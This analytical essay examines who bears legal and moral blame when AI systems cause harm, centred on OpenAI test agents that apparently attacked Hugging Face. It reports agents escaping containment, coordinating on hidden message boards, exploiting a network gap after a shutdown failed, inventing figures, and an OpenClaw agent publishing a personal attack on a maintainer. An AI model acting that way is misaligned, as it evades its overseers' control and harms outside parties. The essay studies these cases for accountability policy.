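In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that product liability applies to ChatGPT, as it does in the suits over suicides. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Even if judges treat ChatGPT as a product, product liability fits the attack on Hugging Face badly, because the agents were taking an internal test and OpenAI had not sold the experimental model to anyone. The rule about dangerous activities fits better, but a judge would first have to accept that testing AI agents' hacking skills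 resembles blasting.

The weakness of strict liability is that it can end a case before anyone establishes what went wrong. If OpenAI had to pay Hugging Face regardless of what had happened inside the company, the two could settle without anyone explaining why the test restarted in July. The settlement would compensate Hugging Face but wouldn't help an investigator assign blame.

### Europe's new directive and a draft in Congress

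The European Union has chosen a form of product liability for AI. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from an update, or from a failure to provide a needed security update, as long as the product remains under its control. In deciding whether a product is defective, judges must also consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after its release, so a company can be liable for harm caused by what its system learns later.

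Other provisions address cases where the evidence is in company records. If a claimant has a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The judge can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

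The directive leaves two large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work, so Hugging Face could not use it. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. Because the test is what anyone could have known, a company gains nothing by avoiding research. But when a failure is new to the whole field, one of the few cases where a true responsibility gap seems possible, the victim may also go uncompensated.

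In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let judges presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal that October. A European company attacked by an AI agent therefore has to rely mainly on its own country's law.

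In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act is much closer to the Hugging Face case. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. It was then a discussion draft with one Republican backer and was far from becoming law. If claimants had to prove fault, the act would add little to the law of negligence. Otherwise, Hugging Face could recover its losses without having to establish who at OpenAI knew what.

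### How a jury divided a fatal crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

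Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). CBT News reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These total $42.6 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

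| | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86.5 million | None in this verdict |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |
| Total | 100% | About $129 million | $200 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims, so the table does not show what he actually paid. Tesla owed about $243 million in all.

Tesla's 33% share is a fair basis for deciding what it should pay, but it doesn't measure how badly the company behaved. The jury was dividing a fixed loss, so the percentages had to add up to 100, whereas blame has no fixed total. If investigators discovered that McGee had also been drunk, his share would rise and Tesla's would fall, even though Tesla's conduct would be unchanged.

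The $200 million in punitive damages is closer to such a measurement, because it is meant to punish. The jury's instructions defined gross negligence as conduct so careless that it showed "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Under the instructions, jurors also had to weigh what Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had. McGee's inattention does not reduce such a penalty, so Tesla could have half his share of the fault and still owe far more than its part of the loss.

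The result differs sharply from the Uber case in Tempe, where only the operator faced criminal charges. This is partly because a civil jury could consider both parties at once and needed less certainty than a criminal jury would. The result also suggests that jurors do not always blame only the person closest to the harm when they see evidence of the company's decisions.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have asked the court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard.

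Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, supports Tesla too. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he filed a brief asking the court either to cancel the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. Five weeks before filing the brief, Uthmeier had sued OpenAI and asked for punitive damages. He may think OpenAI behaved worse than Tesla, but he can hardly object in principle to punishing a company for harm that a user helped cause.

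### Suing the chief executive

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit predates the attack on Hugging Face and concerns ChatGPT, which Florida blames for encouraging suicide and violence and for harming children. Florida's consumer protection law can reach officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a blog post by the lawyer theinnovationattorney. Altman is not liable merely because he is chief executive.

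The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, approved the harmful conduct, and released GPT-4o without enough safety review, although OpenAI's own scientists had urged caution. No court has ruled on these claims, but if true, they would largely meet the conditions of causal contribution, knowledge and control.

Florida has put several kinds of claim side by side, and each requires it to prove something different about the defendants' state of mind:

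| Claim | What Florida must show about the defendants' state of mind | Against Altman too? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | No carelessness, only a defective product or a missing warning | Yes |
| Negligence | That they failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Yes |
| Gross negligence | That they consciously disregarded people's safety | Yes |
| "Willful" unfair or deceptive practices | That they knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unfair or deceptive | Yes |
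| Fraudulent misrepresentation | That they knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, as Florida pleads it | No |

Under the Florida statute, a person can commit a "willful" violation if they merely should have known better, and the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The word can mislead people who read about the result, because in ordinary speech a willful wrong is a deliberate one. A headline saying that Altman had willfully broken the law could be true even if he didn't know he was breaking it but should have.

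Personal liability gives executives a reason to read safety warnings carefully, whereas a company can pass the cost of a judgment on to its shareholders. The effect is weaker if the company or an insurer pays on the executive's behalf. One risk is that prosecutors will choose the most famous defendant, and Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is in charge applies here too. Evidence that Altman chose ChatGPT's features, for example, would show little about his part in OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions, in which employees said he was not deeply involved.

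The suit has made slow progress. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier's earlier investigation of OpenAI has also widened to cover possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in them, since the states had coordinated and hired the same lawyers. Like Florida, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. But they had four more months of evidence than Florida did, and could cite OpenAI's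 admissions about Hugging Face. Only Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which comes closest to the decisions of June and July.

Six of the eight had joined an August 3 letter to Altman in which 15 state attorneys general (2026) complained of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". The difference between inability and unwillingness matters a good deal for blame.

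Most of these claims are about what OpenAI told the public. They avoid many of the difficulties of tracing a harm through hundreds of employees, because a state can compare the company's advertisements with what the company knew. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) notes that consumer protection laws often allow a penalty for each violation and do not require proof that particular people were harmed. The drawback is that a state could win without establishing who was to blame for any death or attack. California's suit over Hugging Face, which also relies partly on unfair competition law, may have the same limitation.

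### What a company knew

Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. Under the "identification doctrine", English judges traditionally held that a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as the company had one. In one case, a Tesco supermarket had charged more for washing powder than its poster promised because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. Britain's highest court held in 1971 that a store manager was too junior to count as Tesco, so the company was not guilty.

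The doctrine favors large companies, whose directors may be several levels away from every mistake. After the Herald of Free Enterprise sank, the ferry company stood trial for manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove that any one sufficiently senior person had been grossly negligent. Parliament later created an offense of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior managers organized the company's activities. Since 2023, a senior manager's guilty mind has also been enough to convict a company of many economic crimes.

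In American federal courts, a company can be guilty of a crime committed by an employee of any rank, if the employee acted at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Sometimes, though, no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In a 1987 case, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several checks at once, each for less than the $10,000 that triggered a report. The trial judge told jurors to add together what the bank's employees knew, an approach called the "collective knowledge" doctrine, and the appeals court approved.

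Under this doctrine, OpenAI knew before July that its agents had reached the internet and were using a message board, because each fact was known to some of its staff. But combining employees' knowledge in this way would also make the software company in the housing office example look reckless, although each of its four employees had acted sensibly. Later American courts have been wary of inferring an intention to deceive from facts known to different people. Combining those facts can show what a company could have worked out, but not what it intended. Bant looks for that intention in the company's regular practices.

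AI agents make it even harder to find someone with a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical agent that exceeds its user's lawful instructions and commits a crime by hiring people through online job platforms, each for one innocent-looking errand. The user wanted nothing illegal, the workers don't know what they are part of, and the law does not recognize a guilty mind in software. In a real case in 2021, a young man told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it answered, "That's very wise." Police later caught him on royal grounds with a crossbow. Under English law, even a few approving words like these can make a person an accessory if they intend to encourage the crime.

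*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict criminal liability for users and hired workers who ignore commonly known risks. It also proposes new offenses for developers, some based on strict liability and others on how developers govern themselves. The governance offenses are a better idea than the strict liability ones. People take a criminal conviction to mean that the defendant did wrong, which may be false if the offense doesn't require fault. If the aim is to compensate victims, civil strict liability can do that without a criminal conviction.

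### When damages become a price

A rich company may come to treat damages as a fee for doing harm, and there is some evidence that fines can affect people this way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied day-care centers in Israel that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time, and lateness did not fall back when the fine ended. Damages that look enormous to the public may also be small to the company. Hanson Bridgett cites estimates that put Tesla's value at about $1 trillion, so $200 million was 0.02% of it, the same proportion as $20 out of $100,000.

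Economists reply that a price can protect people well if it is high enough. Suppose a $3 million monitoring system would remove a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders. Without the system, the company would pay $10 million on average, so even a completely selfish company would buy it. But if victims recover their losses in only one case out of five, because they cannot identify the culprit or afford a lawsuit, the average payment falls to $2 million, and the company saves money by leaving people in danger. A court could correct this by making the company pay five times the damage in the cases that victims win. Punitive damages sometimes have roughly this effect, although juries rarely calculate them this way.

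The economists' reply addresses safety but does not answer the moral part of the objection. Someone who pays a price gets permission in return. Hugging Face did not sell OpenAI the right to enter its servers, and compensation after the attack would not make the attack acceptable. When a court finds negligence, it says that the defendant should have acted differently, even if the defendant can easily afford the damages. A finding of strict liability does not imply this, so it is more like a price. That is a reason to use strict liability to compensate victims and to reserve punitive damages and criminal penalties for defendants whom the evidence shows to be at fault.

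Courts can also order a company to stop, rather than let it continue as long as it pays damages. On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing the attack on Hugging Face among other incidents (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". A judge has to decide the case before the court, even if an order against one developer leaves its rivals free to carry on, and a company that is endangering people cannot demand that everyone else stop first.

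Damages are inadequate when the harm costs more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $1 trillion, it can pay for at most a tenth of the losses before it goes bankrupt. Its owners know this in advance, so even perfectly enforced strict liability gives them too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. If people die, there may be nobody left to compensate, and any incentive for the company to be more careful had to exist before the harm.

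## Deciding in advance who must answer

The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company still has to decide who reads which alerts and who may stop a test. At OpenAI in June, the warnings were scattered among on-call staff, another team and executives. If one person had been responsible for putting them together and had the power to halt any test, she might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If she had neglected the job, it would be much easier to say who was to blame.

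Assigning a duty before any harm occurs can give one person both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. It also makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because someone whose job was to read an alert usually can't plead that she never saw it, as a colleague could. Thompson's proposal to name overseers for an organization's structure relies on the same idea. But a title alone doesn't make a "head of containment" to blame for an escape if she receives no alerts and cannot stop anything.

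### Answering to a body that can judge

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" (quoted in *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026). The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, board or regulator, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. The same citizens could question, judge and punish officials, and an official who lost the vote could face a trial, and then exile or death.

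Several bodies can hold OpenAI to account, but each has limits. METR and Redwood Research could question the company and publish their judgment, but only on the events of one week, and they could not penalize anyone. The board can dismiss executives but relies largely on them for information. California can ask a judge for penalties, but did so only four months after the attack. Before July, no outside body both knew what OpenAI's staff had seen and could make the company stop.

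Bovens also thought that a public process teaches others in similar positions what works and what does not. If a regulator had required OpenAI to explain in early June why its agents were reaching the internet, and had passed on the warning, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have had weeks instead of days to reconsider its own tests.

### Naming a senior officer

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. Banks must also keep a map of who is responsible for what. If a bank breaks the rules, the regulator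 can penalize the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The regime's most relevant case for AI companies involved a computer failure. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Many people had worked on the move, and a separate company was running the new system, but it was Abarca's job to find out whether that supplier was ready. The regulator faulted him for not making sure that TSB properly checked the supplier's assurances.

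Evidence of the regime's wider effects is thinner. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the two regulators that run it, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and most would have known which answer it hoped for. Few people have been fined under the regime, which could mean that managers are taking more care or that the regulators seldom pursue them. In 2025 the British government said it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms, many of which had complained about the paperwork.

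A similar rule would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Outsiders have only anonymous accounts of who made OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions. A statement of responsibilities would have identified one person who had to answer for keeping models contained during tests. Assigning the duty to a company is much less useful. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's compliance plan makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for its obligations under California's AI law. Someone still has to work out which people at that company must act.

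A company could appoint a scapegoat by giving the title to someone with no budget and no power to delay a release, which would make that person a moral crumple zone. Nguyen and colleagues call such an appointment "nominal responsibility". A regulator can reduce the danger by refusing to approve anyone who lacks the authority to do the job. The officer can also reduce it by asking in writing for what she needs. If she requests better monitoring and the chief executive refuses, most of the blame for poor monitoring shifts to the chief executive. She is a scapegoat only if others punish her for something she could not have changed, and not if she could have halted a dangerous test but never looked at it.

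### Recording who approved what

A record of an approval should include who made the decision, what evidence and objections they saw, and when the decision must be reviewed. AISI's statement that a risk "was judged to be acceptable" includes none of this. For June 27, a few lines would have been enough to record who let OpenAI's run continue, why the message board seemed harmless, and whether anyone had asked the evaluation team about it. The leaders who restarted the test in July could then have found the earlier alert in minutes.

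Records mainly improve what colleagues know at the time and what investigators know afterwards. They give nobody more control, so they help most when somebody is to blame but outsiders cannot tell who.

Written records are especially useful when leaders overrule advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. A leader who rejects a written recommendation can't later say that nobody raised the problem. If the advisers give their warning only in a meeting, the people present may remember it differently.

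Adding reviewers can make approval less reliable. Suppose a reviewer who knows that everything depends on her finds a serious fault half the time, and the company adds two more reviewers. If all three work as hard as she did and their mistakes are independent, they will all miss the fault only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But if each assumes that the others are checking, and so finds it only 10% of the time, all three will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). The company is then more likely to release a faulty system than it was with one reviewer, and each reviewer can say that she relied on the other two. Giving each reviewer a different question to answer would avoid most of this problem.

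Box-ticking can also affect a whole company's safety policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess 12 such policies against 65 criteria to see what each one commits the company to do. They observe that new laws increasingly treat these policies as a way to hold companies accountable. But a law that makes a company follow its own policy also gives it a reason to write a vague one, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break.

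### Reporting incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of the most capable models must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

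Such reports are meant to restore the knowledge condition. Once a warning reaches regulators and rival companies, they can act on it, and they lose the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a similar failure. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside it:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
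| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), steals them or alters them without permission, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, as far as anyone has reported |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was physically hurt |
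| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The sightings in May are even less likely to be covered, though they were the most useful warning. A rule that covers only disasters and near-disasters misses the small failures that companies could learn from with the least harm.

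OpenAI has since adopted a broader procedure of its own. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may now flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases may take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

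In one of the first six cases, models used an internal software service as a message board during training, much as the agents in the July attack did. In another, a model searched public code for other people's exposed passwords, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. The new deadlines would greatly shorten that delay, but OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and nobody outside the company can fine it for choosing the slow one.

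People may also hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who found that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. More caution would be welcome among people running hacking tests, but it would be harmful if it led an engineer who had left a connection open to close it without telling anyone.

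American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The program does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI company could make a similar promise to staff who promptly report their own honest errors. The promise should not extend to an executive who reads the report and does nothing, because punishing that executive would not discourage anyone from reporting.

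### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove that access. All three deny leaking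 concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules about sensitive information. It told NPR that each did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the employees' letter, which included keeping models easy to monitor and continuing to work with outside researchers.

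Both sides could be partly right, since a company can find a real violation and punish it more harshly because the employee is a nuisance. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish personnel files, but those reasons don't explain why it would give the employees themselves no written details, if their account is accurate. An independent investigator could compare the three employees' punishments with those of others who had broken the same rules. Without that comparison, the public has no good basis for choosing between the two accounts.

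In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah point out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord committed AI companies to work with an outside evaluator, and President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". All three writers have worked inside a leading AI laboratory or helped whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and they treat the employees' account as more settled than it is. But they are right that an agreement without penalties lets the company judge for itself whether it has complied.

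SB 53 would protect only some of what these employees did. It bars a developer from retaliating against staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, so a report to METR doesn't qualify. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who spoke only to an outside evaluator doesn't have that advantage, even if speaking to the evaluator was part of the job. Adding approved evaluators to the list of permitted recipients would be a simple fix.

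The employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, under rules that cover disputes, conversations with staff and publication. The employees also feared that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. This is harder to check because the people best able to confirm it would be keeping quiet. A steady number of reports through the new incident procedure would be some evidence that colleagues are still willing to speak.

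### Safety cases and the power to halt

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run and did not think they had one. With a safety case, the people in charge instead need a reason to go ahead. They must first make a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power use, restore the knowledge condition by forcing people to write down their assumptions, so that anyone who later learns that an assumption is false knows the work should stop.

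OpenAI came to this gradually. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it was changing its pace because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its risk policy. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold.

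A month later, on September 20, an agent that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later.

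The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Detecting an escape is of little use unless the run is then stopped, so a good safety case also has to show that the shutdown will work. OpenAI could have tested the shutdown in advance by staging a false escape.

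OpenAI stopped the affected run and then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Work restarted on October 1. OpenAI did much better than it had in June and July, because it stopped all similar work after an agent gained unauthorized internet access, even though the agent had apparently harmed nobody. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them, which made it both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms.

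OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written during the pause, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. That is honest, but documents that fall short of a full safety case offer weaker protection. Their arguments may still persuade the people who wrote them, who usually want the run to go ahead. Someone who gains nothing from the run should have the job of attacking those arguments.

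OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the resulting system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
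| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own trained behavior, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations use it | Trained behavior, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI also acknowledges that, during research, it cannot yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm. Because OpenAI has published this, it can hardly claim that the behavior was unforeseeable if another research model acts as the July agents did.

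A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers did not write a stop function into their programs. If the system fails, output from advanced research models also stops. Had this system existed on September 20, the employee who acknowledged the alert could have ended the episode about 19 minutes after it began.

The staff could have stopped the run on June 27 and decided not to, so speed was not the problem. Blame depends more on who may order a stop, whether they can do it without asking an executive, and what happens to them if the alarm is false. An engineer who expects trouble for interrupting a costly run will hesitate for much longer than 35 seconds. A company that wants people to use their power to stop a run should let any on-call engineer do so, and require a more senior person to sign before it restarts. The delay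 costs the company a little, but the signature records who accepted the risk of continuing.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Both belong to OpenAI or the foundation linked to it, so the outside assessors are important. OpenAI has also proposed requiring all leading developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

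### When no arrangement seems to work

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that better duties and procedures are always enough. They argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They analyzed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability. These include familiar conditions, such as responsibility spread across many teams, and some that come from practice, such as engineers who have never heard of the standards that apply to them. They turned each condition into a question an auditor could ask.

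They tried the questions on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents on a personal computer. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts on several sites under an identity that looked human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code elsewhere.

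Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, but the number sounds worse than it is. Two of the conditions are that the AI system lacks the characteristics of a natural person and that it cannot understand and learn from consequences. By the researchers' own reasoning, any current AI system would meet both, including one in a hospital with a named owner, full records and a working off switch. They also acknowledge that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the count.

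Nguyen and colleagues' central claim depends on what "regardless of effort" covers. Accountability needs an actor who can explain, accept judgment and face consequences. If an arrangement has no such actor, questioning within it won't produce one. That is true almost by definition, but only while the arrangement stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They place most of their conditions between the easily fixable and the truly unachievable, and think that changes to rules or incentives could in principle remove them. The truly unachievable conditions involve demands on the machine, such as expecting it to feel remorse. For those, they suggest making humans liable or restricting where people may use such systems.

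So the argument gives a good reason not to permit arrangements that produce harms for which nobody answers. It does not show that anyone must put up with those harms. The OpenClaw agent had an operator who could have explained why it was running unsupervised, apologized and switched it off, but Shambaugh had no way to find that person. Cars without license plates would cause the same problem, and a hit-and-run does not show that drivers are impossible to hold accountable.

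Prohibition also has drawbacks. Many people run agents harmlessly, some have good reasons to stay anonymous, and nobody can recall free software that thousands of people have already copied. A rule for the places where agents interact with strangers would be easier to enforce than a rule about the software. For example, a site that hosts shared code could let an agent submit work only if a person had privately registered as its operator and agreed to reply to complaints. Shambaugh could then have reached that person through the site on the day the attack appeared, and the site could have closed the account if the operator ignored him.
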